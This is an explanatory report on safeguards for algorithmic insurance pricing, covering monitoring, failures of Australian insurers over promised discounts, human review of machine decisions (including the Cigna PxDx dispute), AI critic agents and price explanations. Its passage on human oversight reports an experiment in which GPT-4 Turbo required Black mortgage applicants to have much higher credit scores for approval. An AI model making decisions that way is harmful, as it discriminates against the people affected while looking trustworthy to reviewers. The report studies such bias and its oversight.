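Quotes arrive much faster than claims. If customers accept about 2% of them, an insurer with 1,000 sales a day produces 50,000 quotes a day, or about 2,000 an hour. Suppose its rating engine normally refuses 10% of applicants. Chance alone would typically move the hourly refusal rate by about 0.7 percentage points, so a jump to 13% would stand out within the hour. The insurer can watch the average quote in the same way, ideally comparing it with the same hour in previous weeks, since people who shop at midnight may differ from those who shop at lunchtime.

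Checks on the incoming data can be faster still. Suppose the licensing agency changes a label in its replies, and the insurer's software starts reading every driver's record as clean. If 8% of applicants normally have a conviction, the chance of seeing none in 200 requests is 0.92²⁰⁰, or less than one in ten million. The insurer would receive 200 requests in about six minutes, so a check on the conviction rate could detect the error after around four policies were sold, compared with 115,000 before the insurer had enough claims to estimate their frequency reliably.

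These checks detect changes, so they can miss an error present since the model's first day. A model might underestimate the cost of repairing new electric cars by 30% because the historical data include so few of them. The applications would be valid, the refusal rate normal and the quotes plausible. An automatic check that compares today's figures with last week's would show no change, though an engineer or an experienced underwriter might question the repair estimate.

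An insurer can also independently recalculate a sample of prices and compare them with what it promised in its documents. This catches prices that look plausible but break a rule. Insurers in Australia did too little of this, and pricing errors continued for years.

### Broken discounts in Australia

Haverty and Lamparelli, who advise insurers, argue that an underwriter's mistake used to affect one policy, whereas a flawed model or a bad software update can now affect thousands before anyone notices. Margan makes a similar argument. Neither article includes data, and both make the problem seem newer than it is. An error in an old rating manual also affected every policy priced from it, and the best-documented failures come from fairly ordinary pricing software.

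In October 2021 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, told general insurers to check whether they had delivered the discounts they had promised. ASIC had publicly raised the problem in 2013, 2015 and 2017. Eleven insurers with 68% of the market then reviewed 2,000 promises. According to ASIC's *When the price is not right* (2023), they had overcharged more than 5.6 million customers by an estimated A$815 million, including interest, fees and taxes.

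Nearly half of that money, over A$379 million, came from price floors, which stop a premium falling below a set level. In ASIC's invented example, a customer has a $100 premium, a 10% discount and a $95 floor. The software should check the floor first and then take off the discount, which gives $90. Some insurers' software took off the discount first and then raised the premium to the floor, so the customer was charged $95. A $95 premium would not look odd on a chart, but one test case with the correct premium written beside it would have exposed the mistake.

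Other faults were also mundane. One insurer's system sometimes applied the wrong no-claims discount when blame for an accident changed close to the renewal date, and staff corrected it only after the customer asked. Another insurer had logged 13.5 million manual price overrides, about 12.5 million of them with no reason recorded. When one insurer tried to recalculate a sample of old home insurance premiums, it could match only 60% to what customers had paid.

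The insurers sent ASIC more than 600 reports of suspected failures between October 2021 and April 2023. ASIC excluded 181 from its timing figures because they lacked the necessary dates. Among the rest, the median time to identify a failure was 52 days, but 35 failures had run for more than five years. The median gives small and large failures equal weight, and failures that run for years have more time to affect customers, so the typical overcharged customer probably waited much longer than 52 days.

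Customers could not easily notice pricing errors because they could not see how the insurer had calculated the price. ASIC's *Road testing transparency in car insurance premiums* (2026) found that insurers still did not detail the calculation in quotes and renewal documents. Eight of the eleven insurers found that even employees or associates had not received discounts they were probably entitled to.

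### A price rule that staff knew about

The most fully documented case concerns Insurance Australia Limited (IAL), which sells policies under the NRMA brand. In 2014 it introduced new discounts and, to protect its revenue, a limit on how far a premium could fall from one year to the next. Staff called this limit "cupping". The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited* (2023) explains that if the discounts pushed a renewal premium lower than the limit allowed, the software raised the premium before discounts until the discounted premium was within the limit.

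Suppose a customer paid $1,000 last year, and this year's premium is $1,000 before a 25% discount. She should pay $750. If the software did not let premiums fall by more than 10% a year, it would raise the starting premium to $1,200 so that she paid $900 after the discount. Her renewal documents would show 25% off $1,200, so she could not find the $150 overcharge by checking the arithmetic.

The software worked as IAL had designed it, so monitoring for malfunctions would not have caught the problem. Staff understood the effect on discounts and some raised concerns, but the problem never reached the board. The court accepted that IAL had not intended to mislead customers, but fined it A$40 million.

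An outside supplier that had seen the same problem at another insurer alerted IAL on 14 May 2019. IAL investigated, reported the matter to ASIC on 9 September and removed the limit on 26 September, 135 days after the warning. The limit affected about 1,785,000 renewals in total. At the average rate, roughly 119,000 of those would have occurred between the warning and the removal.

RACQ Insurance's documents described discounts on the premium, but the company applied them only to the basic premium and not to optional extras, according to AAP's *Hefty fine for RACQ after misleading discounts*. A court fined it A$10 million. ASIC (2026) has since sued the company that arranges Budget Direct policies, alleging that it removed online discounts when customers made changes such as a new address. ASIC alleges that the company knew of the problem in 2016 but failed to fix it for years.

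The table puts these cases beside the British one described below. The Budget Direct figures are ASIC's allegations.

| Insurer or brand | What went wrong | Period | Affected | Amount |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| NRMA (IAL) | Undisclosed limit on price falls | March 2014 to September 2019 | 705,000 policies | A$60.2m |
| RACQ | No discount on optional extras | March 2017 to March 2022 | 459,000 customers | A$86.5m |
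| Budget Direct | Discount lost after policy changes | March 2020 to July 2024 | 39,000 customers | A$3.3m |
| Direct Line | Wrong comparison price at renewal | Under rules in force from January 2022 | Not disclosed | About £30m |

The RACQ totals come from ASIC's *RACQ to pay $10 million for pricing discount failures* (2023). The Budget Direct period covers only conduct that ASIC can still sue over.

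ASIC has brought other cases over more elaborate pricing. The Nightly's *ASIC sues QBE over 500,000 ‘misleading’ price discounts* reports ASIC's allegation that QBE's pricing model eroded renewal discounts, in some cases to zero. In a second case against IAL's parent group, ASIC (2023) alleges that an algorithm gave larger relative price increases to customers who were more likely to renew, before it applied their loyalty discounts. If so, the algorithm worked accurately, and the harm came from what it was designed to do.

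### Direct Line's renewal prices

British rules that took effect on 1 January 2022 stop home and car insurers from charging a renewing customer more than an equivalent new customer. Insurers therefore have to calculate the new-customer price for every renewal. Direct Line got that price wrong for some customers and charged them too much, according to the company statement reproduced in DirectorsTalk Interviews' *Direct Line Insurance Group renewal prices higher than they should have been*.

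Direct Line announced the error on 1 September 2023, 20 months after the rules began. It did not say how many customers it had overcharged (The Irish News, *Direct Line to pay out £30m to overcharged home and car insurance*, 2023). It estimated refunds at about £30 million and had already set aside half of this in its 2022 results, which London South East (2023) published on 13 March. It must therefore have known about at least part of the problem within 15 months of the rules beginning. Direct Line agreed with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to review past renewals and compensate customers. This was the first formal requirement of its kind under the new rules.

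Direct Line Group later reported a £104 million charge for compensating customers, but that figure also covers a separate review of claims for written-off cars. The company did not give a technical cause in its statement about the renewal error, so the mistake could have been in the code, the data or the company's reading of the rule.

An insurer could test for such an error by running its renewing customers' details through its new-business system every night and comparing the quotes with their renewal prices. If the system offered someone €287.50 as a new customer and €320 at renewal, the problem would be visible the next morning. The test would miss the error if it made the same mistake about which customers are equivalent, so a different team should write it.

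None of the established failures above came from a wrong estimate of claims. The misplaced price floors were software errors that better testing would have caught, and Direct Line applied a rule incorrectly. IAL chose its limit and failed to disclose it, while RACQ promised something its calculation did not deliver. These cases don't show how quickly insurers find a bad cost estimate. They don't show that bad estimates are rare either, because ASIC was looking for broken promises. A customer whose premium is too low has no reason to complain, and an insurer that finds it has been undercharging can usually just raise its prices.

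### Releasing a new model in stages

An insurer can limit the damage by giving a new model a small share of the business at first. Suppose the new model prices a random 5% of quotes and sells 50 policies a day, while the old model prices the rest. An error in the new model that takes staff a day to find and fix then affects 50 customers instead of 1,000.

Staged release works less well for errors that only claims can reveal. At 50 sales a day, the insurer would need about 18 months to reach 1,082 claims, more than four times as long as under a full launch. It would have sold 27,000 policies by then, whereas a full launch would have sold 115,000 before reaching the same number of claims. Few insurers would run a trial that long, and repair costs would have changed before it ended. An insurer would probably expand the model after a few weeks, when it had ruled out gross mistakes but still knew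 little about the claims.

The trial also requires the insurer to maintain two models, and similar customers may pay different prices depending on which one they get. The insurer should assign each person, rather than each request, to a model. Otherwise, customers could keep requesting quotes until they got the lower price.

### Comparing the new model with the old one

Before an insurer starts using a new pricing model, it can run the old and new models on last year's quote requests and examine the largest differences. If the new model cuts the price for 24-year-olds in London by 40%, someone can ask why. After launch, the insurer can keep running the old model in the background and comparing its prices with the ones customers see.

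A difference isn't necessarily an error, since the insurer bought or built the new model to get different prices. Staff who understand both the software and the risks have to spend time working out which differences make sense. The comparison also misses any error that the two models share. If both took off the discount before checking the floor, both would produce the same wrong price of $95.

ASIC expects insurers to keep and review data on individual policies, including the discounts applied, because totals are unlikely to reveal errors in individual discounts. During their reviews, some insurers had to build emulators of pricing systems they had already shut down. Keeping each version of the model, with the data it received, would have been cheaper than reconstructing it years later.

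### Caps on sales and price changes

A cap on sales limits how many policies the software can bind before a person looks. If an insurer normally sells 20 policies a day to young drivers in one city, it might stop at 40 and ask an analyst to investigate. This helps guard against underpricing, because an insurer tends to sell most where its price is too low. A single cap on total sales would be much weaker, since 20 extra sales to young drivers would barely change a daily total of about 1,000.

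An insurer that pauses its quotes during a surge in sales loses business if the surge has an innocent explanation, such as a rival leaving the market. The analyst also has to answer quickly, because an insurer that pauses drops off the list on a comparison site.

Caps on price changes stop a faulty update from doubling somebody's premium overnight, but they also slow down legitimate corrections. If an insurer charges €70 where it needs €100 and limits increases to 10% at each renewal, it will take four renewals to reach €100.

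This control can itself cause pricing errors. Australian insurers introduced price floors partly to smooth price changes for renewing customers, and the floors became the most expensive source of error in ASIC's review. An insurer has to test a cap together with every discount and rule that affects the same price, because they can each be correct alone and still produce a wrong price together.

### Stopping the software and going back

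An automatic stop halts sales when a measure moves too far from normal, but the threshold is hard to set. Suppose the insurer checks 100 measures every hour, or 2,400 a day. If it stops whenever one of them is more than three standard deviations from its usual value, it should expect about six false alarms a day. At five standard deviations, it should expect about one every two years. These estimates assume that the measures follow a normal distribution, which real ones often don't. But at the stricter threshold, the rise in refusals from 10% to 13% would not trigger a stop. An insurer could use both thresholds, alerting a person at the lower one and halting sales at the higher one.

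Pausing sales for a false alarm is fairly cheap. The insurer sells about 42 policies in an average hour and builds €14 of profit into a €287.50 premium, so an hour's pause costs it about €600. If a misplaced decimal point had cut the price to €28.75, each sale would lose about €206 after commission and costs. That is more than €8,600 an hour at the normal rate of sales, and the low price would soon increase sales.

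Stopping renewals is harder to justify, because a customer who gets no renewal offer may end up driving uninsured. The insurer needs a fallback, usually the previous version of the model, and has to maintain that version and test that it works with current data. If the fault came from outside, for example from a vendor's score that both versions use, switching to the older version won't fix it.

Restoring the earlier version doesn't cancel the policies the faulty one sold. The insurer can refund customers it overcharged, but it may have to keep the underpriced policies in force until they expire. It also has to correct its records. IAL's software used the previous year's premium to calculate the next one, so a customer who had hit the limit once could pay too much in later years, even when the limit no longer applied to her. Switching off the rule left the inflated premium in the data that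 the software would use at the next renewal.

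## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Most of the safeguards described so far eventually rely on a person, such as an analyst who investigates an alert or an underwriter who decides a referred case. They help only if that person can tell a bad price from a good one. This is hard, partly because underwriters' own prices vary so much.

### How well underwriters price on their own

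*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an experiment at a large insurance company. Executives wrote realistic cases, and underwriters priced the same cases independently. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers measured the gap between their premiums as a share of the pair's average. Executives had expected a gap of about 10%, but the median was 55%, the difference between quotes of $9,500 and $16,700.

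The experiment measured disagreement rather than error, since nobody knew the correct premiums. But when two employees of one insurer price the same file that differently, at least one of them must be badly wrong. A senior executive guessed that the inconsistency cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, through lost customers and underpriced policies.

Suppose an underwriter checks the machine by working out her own premium and reporting any difference above 20%. Underwriters' prices vary so much that she would report most files even if the machine were perfect, and replacing its price with hers would often make the price worse. An insurer would probably learn more by asking her whether the facts in the file make sense.

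Underwriters can also agree with each other and be wrong. Rubinstein (2023), in *Behavioral Professionals*, studied records from 2013 to 2020 at one of Israel's largest insurers of commercial vehicles. Each month, the insurer's analysts graded the policies due for renewal. "Go" meant renewing on the same terms, and "No-Go" usually came with advice to raise the price, reduce the cover or drop the customer. Underwriters then dealt with the customers.

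The insurer earned a margin of 16% on 51,684 comprehensive truck policies, but it profited on new trucks and lost money on old ones. Over a truck's first seven years, the annual cost of insuring each 100,000 shekels of its value rose by more than 3,000 shekels, while the premium rose by less than 500. A policy with a claim in the previous period was 12 percentage points more likely to have another, yet its premium rate didn't go up.

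Large customers could explain some of this, because a fleet owner who keeps replacing old trucks might reasonably pay one average rate. But Rubinstein found much the same pattern by age among customers without fleets, whose rates rose by only 1.7% after a claim. When the analysts did react to risk, they often recommended refusing cover instead of charging more. They weighted recent claims heavily, though these predicted almost nothing once Rubinstein accounted for the customer's whole record.

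Rubinstein also sent fictitious applications to competitors through an insurance agency and found that they priced similarly. An underwriter who had moved from a rival would therefore have seen nothing odd. The mistake became obvious only when someone plotted premiums and costs by vehicle age across thousands of policies. After Rubinstein showed the managers early results, the insurer raised its premiums moderately. This is one insurer in a market where customers bargain over price, so the size of the errors may differ elsewhere.

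The most direct comparison of people and machines comes from American car loans. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report an experiment in which a lender randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or to an algorithm. The algorithm earned 10.2% more profit per loan, and its advantage was greater on complex loans.

Lending is only a partial guide to insurance. A lender knows the most it can lose on a loan and can see missed payments within months, whereas a car insurer may wait years to learn the cost of a serious injury. A lender's profit also depends on the interest rate that borrowers accept, so the experiment doesn't isolate skill at judging risk. And because it compared people and software working separately, it doesn't show what happens when one checks the other.

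### What people do with a machine's advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI recommendations in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some got a generic AI that discriminated, and others got one programmed to be fair. The participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those with the fair AI showed less gender bias in their decisions, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

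A reviewer who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice racial bias in a machine's decisions. Mondaq's *Where AI Can Quietly Distort Captive Decision-Making* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers turned 1,000 real US mortgage applications into 6,000 test cases by changing only the applicant's race and credit score. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, a language model now several generations old, to approve or deny each loan and set an interest rate. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants to be approved as often.

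The model's decisions matched those of real lenders for 92.3% of applications, so a reviewer would have had good reason to trust it. Each refusal could look reasonable by itself, and the gap in approvals appeared only when the researchers compared matched files. They then removed it by telling the model to "use no bias", though a smaller gap in interest rates remained.

Better software can make human reviewers less accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI advice of varying quality on job applications. Recruiters given the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those given the weaker one.

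People catch some mistakes, though. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had also heard from the caller, which gave them a second source of information. Underwriters have a similar second source if they phone the applicant, but not if they read only the software's summary.

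Field studies of overrides by insurance underwriters are scarce, and an override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If underwriters change 2% of the machine's decisions, the software may be excellent or the underwriters may not be paying attention. An insurer could compare claims on policies where underwriters changed the machine's decision with claims on similar policies where they accepted it. It couldn't do this for applicants it refused, because it never sees their claims.

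### Seconds per claim at Cigna

The best-known accusation that human review exists in name only concerns US health insurance claims, not underwriting. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) report, from internal documents and former executives, that Cigna's doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor told them. Cigna's system, PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), checks whether Cigna covers the treatment on a claim for the diagnosis given. If not, the claim goes to a doctor, who can sign the denial.

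Patients who sued Cigna in July 2023 allege that its doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that rate, the reviews took about 100 hours in total. At three minutes a claim, they would have taken 15,000 hours, enough to occupy about 47 doctors full time for the two months.

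The patients allege that doctors denied claims in batches of hundreds or thousands. A doctor who spent 20 minutes on a batch of 1,000 would produce the same average of 1.2 seconds per claim, so the average doesn't necessarily mean that a doctor glanced at each claim.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says the patients misunderstand the process. It says PxDx speeds up approvals of covered treatment and picks out claims that lack the diagnosis codes Cigna's coverage policies require. According to Cigna, its doctors then check the procedure, the code, the policy and other basic information before they sign, and can reverse a denial on appeal if they receive evidence that the treatment was necessary. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

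If a denial depends only on whether a code is on a list, a doctor adds little by reviewing it for three minutes instead of one second. A doctor is useful when the code is wrong, for example because a clinic forgot to enter a symptom, but would have to look beyond the basic information on the claim to find the mistake. An appeal can also correct it, but the patient has to do the work.

In March 2025, the judge dismissed the patients' claims for the denied benefits themselves. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, could not pursue their other claims. A Cigna medical officer had stated that PxDx was not used on their insurance claims, and they offered no evidence to the contrary. The other three can still argue that Cigna breached its duties to plan members, and two of them can also sue under California's unfair competition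 law. A judge does not decide the merits at this stage, as Courthouse News points out. On 30 October 2026, the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The two sides had planned to seek rulings on the merits only after the court ruled on the class.

### The odds of finding an error in a sample

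An insurer that cannot afford to read every quote carefully can read a random sample. Suppose 0.5% of its quotes are wrong, and a reviewer reads 200 a day and recognises half of the errors she meets. Each quote she reads then has a 0.25% chance of leading to a catch, and her chance of at least one catch in a day is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005 \times 0.5)^{200} \approx 39\%$$

Over five days she reads 1,000 quotes, and the chance rises to 92%. Both figures depend heavily on the assumptions.

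| Quotes that are wrong | Errors recognised when read | Chance of a catch in one day | In five days |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 50% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.05% | 50% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The delivery driver belongs in the bottom row because nothing in her file mentions deliveries. To learn about them, the reviewer would have to phone her or check outside records. But a reviewer who reads 200 files in an eight-hour day has only 2.4 minutes for each, which is not enough time for calls.

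The calculation also assumes that the reviewer has an independent 50% chance of catching each wrong quote. If all the errors have the same cause, she may recognise every one of them or none. If there is a 50% chance that she understands this kind of error, her chance of catching one in five days is about 50% instead of 92%, and reading for another month would barely improve it. Adding a second reviewer with different experience would help more than having the first read another thousand files.

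Catching a mistake is also only the first step in correcting it. An insurer that produces 50,000 quotes a day would get 250 wrong, and the reviewer would recognise one every two days on average. Her work is useful if the errors share a cause and she reports the one she found to someone who can trace the rest.

Few insurers are likely to know what share of errors their reviewers catch, but they could measure it by planting faulty files among the real ones. If a reviewer caught 50 of 100 planted errors, her true detection rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 40% and 60%. The insurer would have to remove the planted files before they affected a customer, and it would learn only about the kinds of error it had thought to plant.

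Reading quotes that are likely to contain errors is much more efficient than reading quotes at random. If all the wrong quotes fell within a group that made up 2% of the business, a quarter of the quotes in that group would be wrong. The same reviewer would then have a 93% chance of catching at least one error in a day by reading just 20 of them. But somebody has to suspect that group first, so the insurer still needs a random sample to find errors that nobody expects.

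### Who chooses the cases and who can still judge them

Software often determines which cases a person sees and what they see first. The mea Platform product announcement *mea Underwriting Now Generally Available, Bringing Insurance-Specific AI to Every Underwriting Decision* describes AI agents that receive and sort submissions. By the time an underwriter opens one, the system has prepared insights and a recommendation to approve, refer or decline. This saves time, but the underwriter starts from the machine's answer instead of forming her own.

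A system that refers only the cases it is unsure about also never refers its confident mistakes to human reviewers. It would probably class the delivery driver's application as an easy one. In Insurance Times' *The AI can recommend a course of action*, Chloe Smith of the insurer Zurich said that people usually know what they don't know and slow down, but "AI hasn't quite cracked that yet".

An insurer can reduce this problem by also sending underwriters a random share of the cases the system rates as high-confidence. The underwriters would record their own view of the facts, and whether they would accept the risk, before seeing the system's recommendation. Reviewing these files would also keep them in practice on ordinary business.

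Evidence from medicine suggests that people can lose skill fairly quickly when they work with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at Polish clinics that had started to use AI to spot precancerous growths. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found such growths fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. An insurer could run a similar check by turning off the machine's recommendations for one day a month and counting how many planted errors its underwriters caught.

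Insurance leaders in Insurance Business' *'Garbage in, garbage out'* voice the same fear about junior underwriters who cannot think without AI. But one of them, Ling, recalled that the old training also had problems. Early in his career, he would spend three or four days shut in a room extracting figures from a bank's financial statements. When his manager asked for his view of the risk, he realised he didn't have one, because he had spent the whole time gathering information. Software that gathered the figures would have left him more time to form an opinion, as long as it didn't also generate one for him.

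### Having a second AI criticise the first

Because human reviewers may miss errors, an insurer can try to remove more of them before a file reaches a person. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a system built to do this. One AI agent reads a business's application, looks up the insurer's guidelines, and drafts a recommendation to accept, decline or refer. A second agent challenges the draft. It checks each stated fact against the documents, lists unsupported assumptions and broken rules, and tests the draft against at least one hypothetical scenario. The first agent revises its draft once, and an underwriter makes the decision. The agents can only read data, and their output has no field that could bind cover.

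In one test case, a restaurant stated in its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The first agent recommended accepting the application at standard rates. The critic found the contradiction, and the revised recommendation was to accept only if it was resolved.

Roy and Singh compared the agent with and without its critic on 500 cases for which experienced underwriters had agreed on the right answers. They also ran smaller tests with contradictory documents and unfamiliar types of business.

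| Result | Agent alone | Agent with critic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct decisions, all 500 cases | 92% | 96% |
| Correct decisions, 150 complex cases | 85% | 93% |
| Cases containing invented details | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risky cases wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |
| Contradictory files noticed | 13 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Unfamiliar business passed to a person | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |

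The result on unfamiliar business is some evidence against Smith's view that AI doesn't slow down when it should, although the test covered only 20 cases. The critic was most useful on complex cases and made almost no difference on simple ones, where accuracy rose from 98% to 99%. It added only about $0.26 to the cost of each case. About 12% of its objections were false alarms.

Both agents used the same language model, so they could miss the same things. For example, neither fully recognised that a daycare centre on one property triggered a special rule. The critic also checks the draft mainly against the documents it receives, so it would have trouble finding a fact the applicant left out. Roy and Singh describe their results as upper bounds, because real submissions are messier than the curated test cases.

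The table scores the AI's recommendations, not the decisions underwriters would make after reading them. Roy and Singh list the override rate among their measures but report no figure for it. They recognise that underwriters may rely too much on the AI, and they recommend regular audits comparing how often underwriters accept its recommendations with how often the recommendations are right.

Such overreliance could cancel most of the critic's benefit. Suppose that 8% of recommendations are wrong without the critic and underwriters catch half of them, so 4% of final decisions are wrong. The critic cuts the wrong recommendations to 4%. If underwriters stay as alert as before, 2% of final decisions will be wrong. If they come to trust the system and catch only a tenth of its errors, 3.6% will be wrong, close to the 4% without the critic. Dell'Acqua's findings on recruiters suggest that this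 worry is realistic, but only a test with underwriters making the final decisions could show how large the effect is.

### Whether a person has to decide

Some specialist insurers want a person to make every decision. In *AI speeds up underwriting, but the decision stays human* (Davis, 2026), Mike Maletsky, who leads underwriting transformation at Hiscox in the United States, said the company uses AI to remove administrative work and give underwriters more information. "We're not automating the decision-making," he said. He contrasted specialist insurance, where no two customers are the same, with personal insurance, which can largely follow templates.

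Executives at CFC, another specialist insurer, take a similar position. *CFC transformation chief on making change work for brokers* (Davis, 2026) reports that every CFC quote still needs an underwriter. The head of its US business believes AI should inform decisions but not make them (Sellers, 2026, *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them*). In *Meet the expert* (CFC, 2025), its head of data and AI describes letting technology gather information and analyse submissions so that people have more time to apply judgement. These statements establish who makes the decision but not how carefully that person looks at the file, which is the issue in the Cigna case.

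The case for automatic acceptance rests largely on cost. EnterpriseAM's *Can AI promise Egypt’s lenders more borrowers and fewer bad loans?* (2026) cites a World Bank Group finding that reviewing every small loan by hand can use up much of what the lender earns on it. Klivvr, an Egyptian financial technology firm, expects to let AI agents make lending decisions without human approval soon. Synapse Analytics, which sells lending software, says its clients approve up to five times as many customers with 40% fewer bad loans, though these are the company's figures for its own product. EnterpriseAM also warns that a model could exclude women, young people and informal workers if few of them are among a lender's past borrowers.

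A €287.50 car insurance policy includes about €14 of profit. If an underwriter costs €45 an hour, reading the file for 19 minutes uses up all of it. Only about 2% of quotes become sales, so if she had to approve every quote before the customer saw it, she would read about 50 files for each policy sold and have about 23 seconds for each file.

At the same 5% margin, the profit on a warehouse policy with a £1 million premium would pay for more than 1,000 hours of an underwriter's time at £45 an hour. Insurers can therefore afford to have a person decide in the business that Hiscox and CFC describe, though some automate parts of that market too, as Ki does when it follows another insurer's terms. If a person had to approve every quote for ordinary car insurance, each review would probably last only seconds.

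A car insurer can still afford to have people look for mistakes. At 1,000 sales a day, it expects a daily profit of about €14,400, and a full-time reviewer would cost €360 a day, or 2.5% of that profit. The reviewer could read 200 random quotes a day, or read fewer and spend the rest of the day phoning customers to ask what they use their cars for.

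## Explaining a price and saying who is responsible

A driver paid €500 for car insurance last year, and her renewal price is €620. She has had no accident and has not moved house or changed her car, so she phones the insurer to ask why the price rose. "Transparency" in pricing could mean telling her how the insurer's model works, why she got this particular price, or which firm's action raised it. An insurer may be able to answer one of these questions fully but not the others.

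### A formula, a breakdown and a record

An insurer can show how its model works if the model is a formula that people can read. A traditional model starts from a base premium and adjusts it for each fact about the driver. Some newer models are readable too. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes a type that adds together a separate curve for each factor and terms for pairs of factors. An actuary can plot the curve for age and check whether it makes sense.

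The formula is the same for everyone, so the driver also needs a breakdown of her own price. Suppose the average customer pays €450, and the insurer adds €4 for each point that a driver's score from a data vendor is above the average of 35.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average premium | €450 | €450 |
| Her type of car | +€40 | +€40 |
| Her low mileage | −€10 | −€10 |
| Vendor's score (40, then 70) | +€20 | +€140 |
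| Her premium | €500 | €620 |

Every figure in the table is correct. The insurer can truthfully tell her that the score caused the whole increase, but it received only the score and doesn't know why it rose from 40 to 70. She may have braked harder this year, or the vendor may have put somebody else's trips in her file or changed how it calculates scores.

If the vendor has kept its old model and the records of the driver's old trips, it can run both versions of the model on both years of driving.

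| | Last year's trips | This year's trips |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vendor's old model | 40 | 42 |
| Vendor's new model | 68 | 70 |

Her own driving added 2 points, which cost her €8, and the new model added 28 points, which cost her €112. Most of the increase therefore came from a decision the vendor's staff made about all drivers.

Tracing an increase like this requires a record of every message between the firms, with the time, the sender and the version of the model that produced it. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) recommends a similar record for audits, containing each price, the facts behind it, the time, the model version and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the data. If anyone altered the data later, recalculating the hash would give a different code.

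Insurers that use language models need to store the outputs as well as the inputs. In *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025) used a language model to extract the cause of injury from 3,000 synthetic workplace claims. They saved its raw answers because such models can respond differently to the same text, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The model put the cause in the right category for 83 of the 100 claims they checked. If an insurer based a price on a wrong answer and didn't save it, running the model again might not reproduce the mistake.

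### When a breakdown misleads

The breakdown was easy to calculate because the formula only adds things up. For more complicated models, analysts often use Shapley values, which *Shapley Values* (2025) describes as a standard tool for explaining predictions. The idea comes from a 1953 method for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The software starts from the average price, reveals the customer's facts one at a time, and notes how much each one moves the price. Since the order can matter, it averages over every possible order. The contributions always add up to the gap between the customer's price and the starting point. With a simple additive formula and unrelated facts, each one is

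$$\text{contribution} = \text{charge per unit} \times (\text{customer's value} - \text{average value})$$

For the driver's score this year, that is €4 × (70 − 35), or €140.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) points out that the software also has to assume something about the facts it hasn't revealed yet. That assumption matters when facts tend to go together. Suppose a rating engine adds €200 for high mileage and ignores commute length, and it is pricing a policy for a driver with high mileage and a long commute. Half of all drivers have high mileage and half have a long commute, but 90% of the long commuters have high mileage.

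Drivers pay an average of €100 for this charge. If the software reveals her mileage first, the expected charge rises to €200, and her commute then adds nothing. If it reveals her commute first, the expected charge rises to €180, because someone with her commute probably drives a lot, and her mileage then adds €20. Averaging the two orders attributes €60 to her mileage and €40 to her commute, even though the engine never used her commute.

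The analyst can instead have the software treat the facts as unrelated, which gives €100 for mileage and nothing for the commute. This describes the engine's calculation better, but with a more complicated engine the software can end up pricing people who can't exist, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years of claim-free driving. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the simple formula above holds for the first method only if the facts are independent. Both methods are in use, so an insurer that sends out a breakdown should record which one it chose.

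Related facts make a price hard to explain even without Shapley values. If an insurer buys two nearly identical driving scores, it could charge €4 a point for one of them or €2 a point for each. Customers would pay almost the same either way, but the breakdowns of their prices would look quite different.

A price breakdown can also mislead a customer. Suppose an engine adds €300 only for young drivers of fast cars, and such drivers are rare. If she is one of them, the Shapley method assigns about €150 to her age and €150 to her car. She might conclude that a slower car would save her €150, when it would save her the full €300. The insurer could avoid this by running the engine again with the slower car and telling her the new price.

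In 2019 New York told life insurers that price with algorithms to explain why some customers pay more than others. Swedloff (2020), in *The New Regulatory Imperative for Insurance*, doubts that such explanations can do what regulators want. He argues that AI finds correlations rather than causes, so any causal story built from thousands of characteristics will be "at best, a post hoc rationalization". He is right that an insurer may not know why a factor goes with more claims. But it can still calculate what a customer would have paid with a different score, and anyone with access to the pricing engine can check the answer.

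### Testing prices from outside

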